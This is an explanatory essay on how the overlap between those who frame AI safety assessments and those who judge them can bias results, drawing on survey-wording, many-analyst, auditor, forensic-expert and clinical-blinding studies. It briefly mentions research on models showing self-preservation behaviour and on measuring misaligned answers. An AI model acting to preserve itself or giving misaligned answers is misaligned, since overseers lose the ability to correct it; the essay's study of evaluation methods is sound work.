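# When the people who frame an AI safety question also judge the answer

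## The jobs in a safety assessment and who does them

An AI safety assessment is meant to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether the precautions around it are good enough. Companies run assessments before they release a model, researchers run them to compare models, and regulators have begun to require them. Most people who rely on the results see only the conclusion, not the tests. Somebody has to decide what to ask and what the answers mean, and often the same people decide both.

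Suppose five people at an AI company have to decide whether a new model is safe to release. They write ten questions about its dangers, such as whether it gives meaningful help to someone making a pathogen, can break into a company network, or hides its own mistakes, and run a test for each. Eight results look clean, one is bad and one is unclear. They then decide that the unclear result is fine, agree that nine out of ten is a sensible pass mark, and report that the model passed. Nobody has lied, but an outsider who hears "passed" can't tell whether the model is safe or the team happened to ask questions that suited it.

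### Five jobs

The team did five jobs that different people could have done. It framed the question by choosing ten dangers and the words for them. It ran the tests that produced the evidence, then scored that evidence, turning an unclear result into a clean one. It also set a threshold and concluded that the model could be released.

The *framer* decides what an assessment asks, including its wording and scope. The *judge* decides what the answers or test results show. *Overlap* means that the same person, team or organisation does both. A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act or investigate further, and the pass mark is a small-scale example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes company policies as triggering extra scrutiny and safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Setting a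 threshold can be part of framing or judging, depending on when it happens. The pass mark of nine out of ten would have been part of the question if the team had fixed it before running anything, but the team picked it afterwards, which made it part of the verdict.

Four kinds of AI assessment commonly combine these jobs:

- **Expert surveys.** Researchers carry out an *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting probabilities or other judgements from specialists, and then interpret the replies to questions they wrote themselves.
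- **Benchmarks.** The authors of a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, usually also write the *answer key*, the answers or tests against which they mark a model right or wrong.
- **Red-team tests.** *Red-teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, and a developer that commissions it can choose the *threat model* (who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources) and then decide how serious the findings are.
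- **Safety cases.** A *safety case*, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context, and a developer may both write the argument and decide that it holds.

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Developers have since made more use of *outside evaluators*, organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's claims. But developers' commitments to external evaluation are loose. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate"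 and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Some laws are stricter; Illinois, for example, will require large developers to retain a third party for a yearly audit.

An outside evaluator also doesn't necessarily take over all five jobs. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators have tested a model through an external interface before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even when outsiders get non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. So an outsider may produce the evidence while the developer still influences the framing and what the public hears.

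Some overlap is reasonable, because the people who built a model know where it is likely to break and have information that nobody else has. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report with authority on where training data came from or what a model cost to build.

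### Three routes from overlap to bias

The person who frames the questions has trouble seeing what they leave out. The classic evidence is an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The researchers showed students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. One group's tree listed six named causes plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each heading.

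When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed from the tree, the share under "other" should have risen sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. The students assigned the rest to the three causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

Expertise helps less than one would hope. Slovic and colleagues repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, did find that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

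A list of ten dangers works much like a fault tree with branches missing. If the team forgot an eleventh danger, the list won't show the omission, and the ten results will seem to cover more of the whole than they do. An independent judge who receives only the list and the results has the same problem, so bringing in a new judge does little to help unless someone other than the team also writes questions.

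The team can also misread an answer because its question was ambiguous. Suppose the team hired a biologist to run the pathogen test, and the biologist reported that the model gave "no meaningful help". The team meant help to a novice, but the biologist meant help to a trained colleague, who would have known most of it already. Someone outside the team might ask which was meant. The people who wrote the question are less likely to ask, because they only ever saw one meaning in it.

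The psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly measured something close to this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). They had speakers say ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either person could have had the gun. Speakers consistently overestimated how often the listener understood them. The university's account of the study, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that across 40 pairs, speakers overestimated 46% of the time and made the opposite error 12% of the time, even though the experimenters had warned them that the sentences were ambiguous.

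Keysar and Henly also played recordings to observers who knew what the speaker intended but took no part in the exchange. These observers did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker was understood, which suggests that the overestimation comes from being the speaker rather than from knowing the intention. Reading a test report isn't the same as saying a sentence aloud, so applying this result to safety assessments is an inference. Survey researchers have a more direct tool, the *split-ballot experiment*, in which they give random groups different wordings of one question to measure the effect of the wording.

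Finally, someone who holds both jobs can move the threshold after seeing the results. The movement can be tiny. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure misbehaviour in AI models, took one fixed set of model answers that an AI grader had scored for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fit what people want from the model. Answers with low scores counted as misaligned, and the cut-off was 30. Whether a score of exactly 30 fell on one side of the line or the other moved the misalignment rate between 26.87% and 42.00%. If a company had promised to hold a model back when more than a third of its answers were misaligned, the same answers would have passed under one reading and failed under the other. (The paper also shows a partial fix. When the researchers averaged over the scores the grader considered likely, instead of taking its single top choice, the rate was 32.71% either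 way.)

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices open to a researcher: the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, how many retries to allow, how to read a refusal, and which metric to report. Many of these choices have no principled default. A team that makes them after seeing the results can drift towards the pattern it hoped for without cheating, because each choice is defensible by itself. Thresholds in company policies leave similar room for discretion because companies often rely on internal proprietary tests and third parties have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

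When the same people frame a question and judge the answer, they can show how much the result depends on their judgment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is a review whose authors wrote a scoring rubric, applied it themselves, and worked out how a stricter and a more generous rater would have scored the same studies. For example, if a model showed a worrying behaviour only after researchers had told it that it wanted to preserve itself, the strict rater would mark the study down. The generous rater would accept it if the study argued that real use could influence the model in a similar way. Readers can see which conclusions depend on who was scoring. However, both of these raters are hypothetical, and the authors who did the original scoring also decided how they would score.

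### Incentive and expectation

Two different things can push a judge off course, and people often run them together.

A *conflict of interest* is a stake in the result that could sway a judge. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, stresses that the conflict exists whether or not the judge is swayed. It is a fact about someone's situation, not an accusation about their motives, which outsiders usually can't establish anyway. The stake can be professional advancement or recognition as well as money, so a researcher who wants a striking finding has a conflict just as a company with a launch date does.

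The other is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and read evidence in favour of what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed decades of experiments and found it well documented even among people with nothing at stake. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test only sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", the experimenter says yes each time and they never find out that they are wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show them at once. An AI team that believes in its safety filter can make the same mistake by testing it only with the kinds of request it built the filter to catch.

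Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain that internal evaluations fall short because developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of their own systems and commercial reasons to conclude that the systems are ready. These problems need different remedies. Paying the judge from another source weakens an incentive but doesn't change what the judge expects, while hiding which result the team hoped for mostly reduces expectations and leaves the incentive in place. An unpaid volunteer who has admired the model for months has little conflict of interest but strong expectations, and the opposite is true of a contractor who has never seen the model but wants to be hired again.

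### A simple model

A little arithmetic helps to show why fixing one job leaves the others as they were. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real assessments. Suppose that a model has a real problem. The chance that the assessment ends up reporting it is

c × d × r

where c is the share of possible problems that the questions cover, d is the chance that a test reveals a problem the questions do cover, and r is the chance that the judge reports what the test revealed.

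| Who frames and who judges | c | d | r | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team does both | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Same framer, fully candid judge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Second framer with independent coverage, same judge | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.504 |
| Second framer and candid judge | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.672 |
| Second framer with the same blind spots, same judge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

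The 0.84 comes from assuming that the second framer also covers 60% of problems, independently of the first. Each misses 40%, so both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Perfect candour alone can't raise the result above 0.48, because a judge can't report a problem that the tests didn't reveal.

A d of 0.8 is generous for rare harms. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 1,000, and responses are independent, then 100 trials will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. Raising d to 0.8 would take roughly 1,600 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows more generally that below a certain rate of harm, no benchmark of feasible size can meet a set standard of evidence for safety, even if it finds no harm.

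The model also ignores false alarms, so a judge who reported every slight irregularity as a danger would have a perfect r. And it assumes r stays the same when c changes, which may be too optimistic. If the first team had avoided awkward subjects, a second framer's questions would lead to awkward findings, and the original judge might report a smaller share of them. If r were only 0.5 for those new findings, adding the second framer would raise the total to 0.456 instead of 0.504.

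The result depends most on the assumption that the two framers are independent. If the second framer covers only a quarter of what the first one missed, c rises to 0.70 and the result to 0.42. A colleague with the same training who starts by reading the first team's ten questions may cover even less, because they are in much the same position as the mechanics with the shortened tree.

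## Survey evidence that question writers shape the answers

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments to measure how much a question's wording affects the answers. They give different wordings to randomly assigned groups. Such groups hold much the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

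Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1941. One group of Americans answered whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another answered whether it should forbid them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% of the first group said no to allowing the speeches, but only 46% of the second said yes to forbidding them, though the two answers are logically the same. Leaving out people who gave no opinion raises the figures to 75% and 54%. So whether "forbid" gets a majority depends on whether the pollster, acting as judge, counts people who gave no opinion.

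The usual explanation is that "forbid" and "allow" both sound extreme, so people hesitate to say yes to either. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, ran four experiments with 1,008 German adults and traced the gap in answers to indifferent people, who want neither to forbid something nor to allow it and so say no to both questions. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, found that the verb affects how people with similar attitudes translate them into yes or no, and concluded that the two questions are equally valid.

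If that is right, neither wording is a trick. The mistake is to read "no, don't forbid it" as support for allowing it, and a judge who has seen only one wording has no reason to suspect a problem. Suppose a company asks its reviewers whether there is a reason to block a release, and they say no. Some of them might also have said no if asked whether they were satisfied that the model was safe.

Researchers, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), have since repeated the comparison on subjects ranging from X-rated films to salt on winter roads. The gap is large on average, but it varies a lot between questions and sometimes reverses, so pollsters can't apply a standard correction. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws on Schuman and Presser to recommend offering a "don't know" option when the aim is to collect informed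 opinion.

### Answer scales as hints

A framer can also influence people through the choice of answers offered. In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked 132 adults, and 79 employees in a second experiment, how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others from a scale that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". People given the lower scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours.

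Hardly anyone counts the hours of television they watch, so people estimate. They assume that whoever wrote the scale knew roughly what was normal and put it in the middle. That assumption also affects what they conclude about themselves. West Germans at the time watched about two hours a day, near the top of the low scale. People who answered on that scale rated television as more important in their lives and were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure time.

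The finding has held up well. Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They measured most of the effects with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The scale effect had a d of 0.50 in the original study and 0.49 in the repeat. They found no sign that it depended on the country or on whether people took part online.

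Another of the 13, anchoring, matters for anyone who asks experts for numbers. Klein and colleagues gave people a figure that was clearly too high or too low, then asked them to estimate a quantity such as the population of Chicago. The anchors moved estimates by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations. Question order had a smaller effect (d of about 0.3). People were more willing to admit reporters from a hostile country if they had just said whether that country should admit theirs.

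Earlier studies had also reported that a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative and that a faint picture of banknotes made them more supportive of the existing social system. Klein and colleagues found effects close to zero for both. People do respond to information they think a question contains, but that is no reason to think every incidental detail on the page sways them.

### Who is asking

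Respondents' answers also depend on who they think is asking. In *What is Sexual Harassment?*, Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) presented the same survey to some people as coming from a feminist organisation fighting harassment and to others as coming from a neutral research institute. The apparent sponsor significantly affected the answers.

Galesic and Tourangeau describe three ways this could happen. People may try to give the answers they think the sponsor will find most useful. They may use the sponsor's identity to work out what an ambiguous question means. Or the sponsor may remind them of relevant events they would otherwise have forgotten. The explanation matters because the feminist organisation's version of the survey was the more accurate one if its name reminded people of events they had forgotten, but the less accurate one if they were trying to be helpful.

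Anderson, Namie and colleagues (2021) varied the stated topic of a study about sexual violence and found that the number of reports varied with it. They couldn't tell whether the label "sexual assault" had raised the number, the other labels had lowered it, or both. Calling one sponsor neutral doesn't resolve the same ambiguity about sponsors. *The Presentation of a Web Survey* (2009) also considers whether a sponsor's name affects who responds, as well as how they answer. An AI company that invites outside specialists to comment on its model faces both problems, since the specialists know who is asking and can decline.

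### Many teams, five questions

The experiments so far change one detail at a time, but a framer makes dozens of choices at once. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) measured the combined effect of those choices in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*.

The organisers collected five claims about moral judgment, negotiation and prejudice, each with some unpublished evidence behind it. They recruited 15 teams of researchers, and up to 13 of them supplied a study of each claim. Apart from the few people who had worked on the original studies, the teams didn't know how anyone else had tested the claim or what the result had been. The organisers also turned each claim into an open question, so the teams wouldn't know which answer to aim for.

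Together with the original versions, this produced 64 designs. About 7,500 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each completed one randomly chosen design for each question, and a survey firm then supplied about 7,500 more people for a complete rerun. Random assignment means that differences between the designs' results can't be due to different kinds of people having taken them.

For four of the five claims, one team's design found a statistically significant effect in favour (larger than chance alone would usually produce) while another team's found a significant effect against. The same happened for three of the five in the rerun. Even the narrowest range of effect sizes for any claim ran from a d of −0.37 to 0.26. The design counts shown here come from Landy, Jia and colleagues' 2019 poster on the project, and the average effects come from the later paper.

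| Claim | Significantly for | Not significant | Significantly against | Average effect (d), both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People admit to automatic prejudice | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| People morally praise needless work | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| In doping, a league's rules matter more than the law | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| People who judge by moral rules are happier | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.08 |

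Twelve of the 13 designs on prejudice gave a significant result, even though the average effect was zero. Almost any team working alone would therefore have had a finding to publish.

The original researchers on that question asked students whether they agreed with statements such as "I sometimes have prejudiced feelings", with the added claim that they couldn't prevent those feelings. About three-quarters agreed. Landy and colleagues now suspect that softeners like "sometimes" nudged people towards agreement, and that combining having the feelings with not intending them in a single item was also a problem. Those look like minor drafting decisions that nobody would have thought to report as a limitation.

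To separate the effect of design from luck, Landy and colleagues used a standard model:

y = μ + u + e

Here y is the effect measured with one design, and μ is the average true effect across designs. The term u is the difference between this design's true effect and that average, and e is sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who took part. Depending on the claim, sampling error accounted for 1% to 24% of the variance in the first run and 1% to 22% in the second. Landy and colleagues attribute the rest to design, since the participants came from one pool.

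Those percentages are a little misleading, because large samples shrink e and so make u look dominant even when it is small. The size of u is more informative. For the prejudice claim in the first run, u had a standard deviation of about 0.53 around an average effect of 0.07. If the model is right, a new team designing a study would have had about a 55% chance of choosing a design whose true effect was positive. For the claim about needless work, the average effect was 0.33 and the standard deviation was about 0.30, so that chance would have been about 86%.

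In the study by Landy and colleagues, teams whose designs produced large effects on one question were no more likely to do so on another, and team identity explained none of the spread in results. Poor designs weren't the main cause of the spread either. Outside scientists rated how informative each design was, and the results were much the same without the 18 designs that scored below 5 out of 10. These findings support using several framers instead of looking for one good one.

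The rerun matters most for AI testing. Across the 64 designs, results from the first and second groups of participants correlated at 0.92. All five original findings held up when Landy and colleagues retested them with the original materials and combined the two runs. But three of the five claims lacked support once they averaged the results across everyone's designs. Repeating a framer's test mostly reproduces the framer's answer. A company that reruns its own evaluation and gets the same score knows the test is consistent, but not whether someone else's test of the same danger would give the same result.

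Landy and colleagues also asked 141 scientists to predict the results from the materials and sample sizes alone. The average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the effects the designs produced. Much of that came from knowing which claims were likely to be true, but the forecasters could also tell, to some extent, which designs for the same question would give stronger results. This is encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to review test questions in advance, but it also suggests that a framer could pick a design likely to produce the result they want. However, the average forecasts varied far less than the actual effects, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with 0.56.

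It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to an AI assessment. The organisers recruited teams through their own networks and limited them to online questionnaires of five minutes or less, which probably made the designs more alike. Most of the teams also had no stake in the answer, unlike a company testing its own model. On the other hand, "Can the model break into this network?" leaves less room for interpretation than a question about trust or happiness, which can be measured in many reasonable ways, though someone still has to choose the network. Whether a model is deceptive seems closer to the questions that Landy and colleagues studied.

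### The same data, different analysts

Many-analyst studies give different analysts the same data, so they measure how much freedom the judge still has once the data are fixed. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine didn't. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to odds nearly three times as high.

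Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain-scan dataset and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and the teams disagreed substantially about several of the hypotheses.

None of the red-card teams found a significant effect in the opposite direction, whereas Landy and colleagues found significant reversals for most of their claims. This suggests that framing may be able to change a conclusion more than analysis can, but the comparison is loose because the studies covered very different subjects.

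### Specialists and firm opinions

Most participants in the wording experiments were members of the public answering questions about their habits or attitudes. Safety assessments rely on specialists' answers to technical questions, and specialists might ignore a misleading scale because they know the subject.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) expected this too in *Response Scales as Frames of Reference*, but found otherwise. They gave short reports about imaginary patients to 67 doctors in Swedish hospitals, who averaged 8.5 years of experience, and to 80 first-year medical students. One patient, a 41-year-old woman, lacked energy about twice a week. She had ticked that answer near the top of a scale that started at less than once a month in one version, and near the bottom of a scale that went up to more than once a day in the other.

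The doctors rated her symptom 4.13 out of 10 for severity in the first version and 2.30 in the second. The students rated it 5.35 and 2.92. Across the six symptoms the researchers tested, the scale influenced the doctors as much as it did the students. For three of the six, it also changed how strongly they recommended seeing a doctor.

This experiment is the closest of these to an AI assessment because the doctors were judging other people's answers. They hadn't written the scale and had nothing to gain from either verdict, yet the choice of scale still affected their conclusions. Using a separate judge therefore doesn't prevent the framing from influencing the verdict. An outside reviewer who reads that testers rated a model's ability to help with a cyberattack at three out of five is in a similar position to the doctors.

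Schwarz and colleagues point out that each report described only one symptom, and they expect the scale to matter less to doctors who have more information or use the checklist routinely. When the researchers asked what might be causing each symptom, the scale made no significant difference to the doctors' first suggestion, but it changed the students' first suggestion for three of the six symptoms. Experience seems to have helped the doctors more with identifying causes, which they had learned a lot about, than with judging severity.

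Other evidence also suggests that question design matters less when people hold firm opinions. Indifferent people account for much of the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions. The response scale has less effect on reported television viewing when people can easily recall relevant information, and their certainty and response speed both help predict its effect. Strong effects can also persist when different people frame the question, since results from 12 of the 13 designs in the poster's count showed that extreme first offers reduce trust.

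An expert in a field can still lack a firm answer to a particular question, though. A security specialist can check the logs to see whether a model completed a hacking task, but has much less to go on when estimating the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe within ten years. An anchor or a response scale would probably influence the second answer more. The same concern applies to surveys of AI researchers.

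## Evidence on biased judging from audits, courts and clinical trials

The experiments on wording changed the question and measured how much the answers changed. Studies of auditors, expert witnesses and doctors provide evidence on biased judging. These professionals often work with forms, scales and measurements that someone else has fixed, so researchers can keep the question the same and vary only who pays the judge, which side the judge is on, or what the judge already knows.

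### Who hires and pays the auditor

The most thorough study of incentives took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with high pollution potential must send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure a set list of pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and enter the readings in a standard report, so they don't choose the questions. But the plants chose and paid their auditors directly, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable.

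In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and 240 to stay on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
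|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Who re-checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

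Before the fee changed, many auditors charged less than the roughly 40,000 rupees it cost to audit a textile plant properly. Duflo and colleagues infer that they often didn't take all the measurements. The new fee covered the full cost and left a small profit.

Staff from the engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the same way. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they would never audit these plants. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the college staff to a sample of plants on the old system, without warning the auditors, to find out how accurate the ordinary reports were.

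The old-system auditors' reports were not accurate. For airborne particles, these auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of readings exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. If the clustering just below the limit had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

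Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The averages imply that for every 100 violations the colleges found, auditors reported about 35 under the old system and about 86 under the new one. In the simple model of an assessment given earlier, this is an improvement in d × r, because an auditor who skips a measurement neither finds nor reports the problem. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still put 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

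Better auditors can't explain the difference, because nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems, which differed in who hired the auditors and who might check their work. Reports from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants under the new system.

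Pollution was also lower at the new-system plants. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

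The trial can't show which part of the new system caused its effects. Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks all started together, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if the auditor were paid from a central pool. Re-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

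The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the reform, and reported pollution at new-system plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to old-system plants, although something else could have changed at the same time. Higher income alone probably didn't make auditors more honest, since firms that worked in both systems had the extra money and still under-reported at their old-system plants. But there is no experimental evidence that one cheap piece of the reform would work alone. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and re-checkers would eventually collude.

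### Which side the expert is on

An auditor who records a reading they never took presumably knows it is false, but experts who take a side often seem not to notice that this affects their judgment.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this question by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts had attended a free two-day workshop on assessing sex offenders and agreed in return to do paid work on what they believed was a large batch of case files. Each met a real lawyer, who led them to think they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. They all then received the same four files and scored each offender on two standard risk scales.

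Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference between the groups reached d = 0.85, a large effect. In other settings, experts' scores on these scales rarely differ by more than a few points, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*. Not every expert favoured the side that had hired them, though.

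The effect was stronger on the PCL-R, which asks the expert to rate psychopathic traits, than on the Static-99R, which adds up mostly factual items such as past convictions. Experts using a standard scale can also choose how to present the score. Chevalier and colleagues found in *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* that evaluators who worked for the defence preferred to give reoffending rates over five years and to mention the uncertainty, while those who worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates, which are higher.

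Real cases can't separate this kind of drift from selection. A defence lawyer may hire a psychologist who was already sceptical of risk scores, so the two sides' experts could differ before anyone pays them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016) points out that most studies of expert partiality have this weakness. Murrie and colleagues avoided it by assigning experts to sides themselves, so their result, if anything, shows only part of the difference that arises when a party can pick its expert.

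Later experiments have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The assignment made no significant difference to how credible they rated the child's statement, but it did affect which evidence they stressed. The defence group gave more weight to points that undermined the statement. Half the participants had to test each piece of evidence against several competing explanations in a grid, but this didn't reduce the effect. The stakes were low (participants earned a voucher for five or seven euros) and many participants were still students, so the study is a weaker test than the one with the four files. Otzipka and Volbert also review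 an earlier pair of experiments in which letters from opposing sides produced no allegiance.

Accountants have shown a smaller version of the same effect. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which accounting rules left the right treatment unclear. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21% (d of about 0.37). The cases were hypothetical, and nobody's fee depended on the answer.

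Some of the auditors worked out their own figures before deciding whether to accept the company's, and the others did so afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, so outside reviewers may not be safe from a developer's reasoning even if they form their own view first.

Two further experiments looked at whether people can drop a role when they have a reason to. In the first, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer of a company, its seller, and an agent for each. The agents advised their own side, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a cash bonus if it came close to the value a panel of professors had settled on, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

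The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups. In the last experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right.

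How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. These favoured the agent's own side whether the agent received a fixed fee or pay that depended on the sale price or the client's goodwill. In the last experiment, where everyone had a fixed fee, sellers' agents still gave valuations about $5 million higher than buyers' agents did. With only 56 agents in each experiment, Moore and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect of pay. Even so, the result suggests that a flat fee doesn't make judges neutral if they have already spent time arguing for the client.

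This can be reconciled with Gujarat, where fixed fees were part of a system that worked, if the auditors' misreporting there was mostly deliberate. Re-checks and random assignment remove the reward for inventing a number, but there is no reason to expect them to correct a bias that the judge can't see. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Forensic evaluators fit this description. In surveys covered by *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, they saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower as a way to correct bias.

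### What the judge expects to see

Clinical trials come closer to showing how expectation affects judgment when there is no paying client. Someone has to decide whether each patient's wound has healed or their angina has improved. If that person is blinded, meaning they don't know which treatment the patient received, their hopes for the treatment can't affect the score.

Some trials have had both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients in all. It compared the assessors' odds ratios, which are the odds of treatment failure in patients given the new treatment divided by the odds in the comparison group. A lower ratio makes the new treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times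 those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%.

Unblinded assessors can make a treatment look much better by scoring only a few patients differently. For example, if blinded assessors count 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 in the comparison group, the odds ratio is 0.67. If unblinded assessors count ten of those 40 failures as successes and agree about everyone else, the odds ratio falls to 0.43, even though the two groups of assessors agree on 95% of patients. In the median real trial, changing the scores of about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates.

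High agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that neither is biased if their few disagreements all point the same way. The imaginary AI team that changed one unclear result out of ten to a clean one altered a larger share of its scores than that.

The unblinded assessors were lenient towards all patients, but more so towards those on the new treatment. They found 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the new-treatment groups and 18% fewer in the comparison groups.

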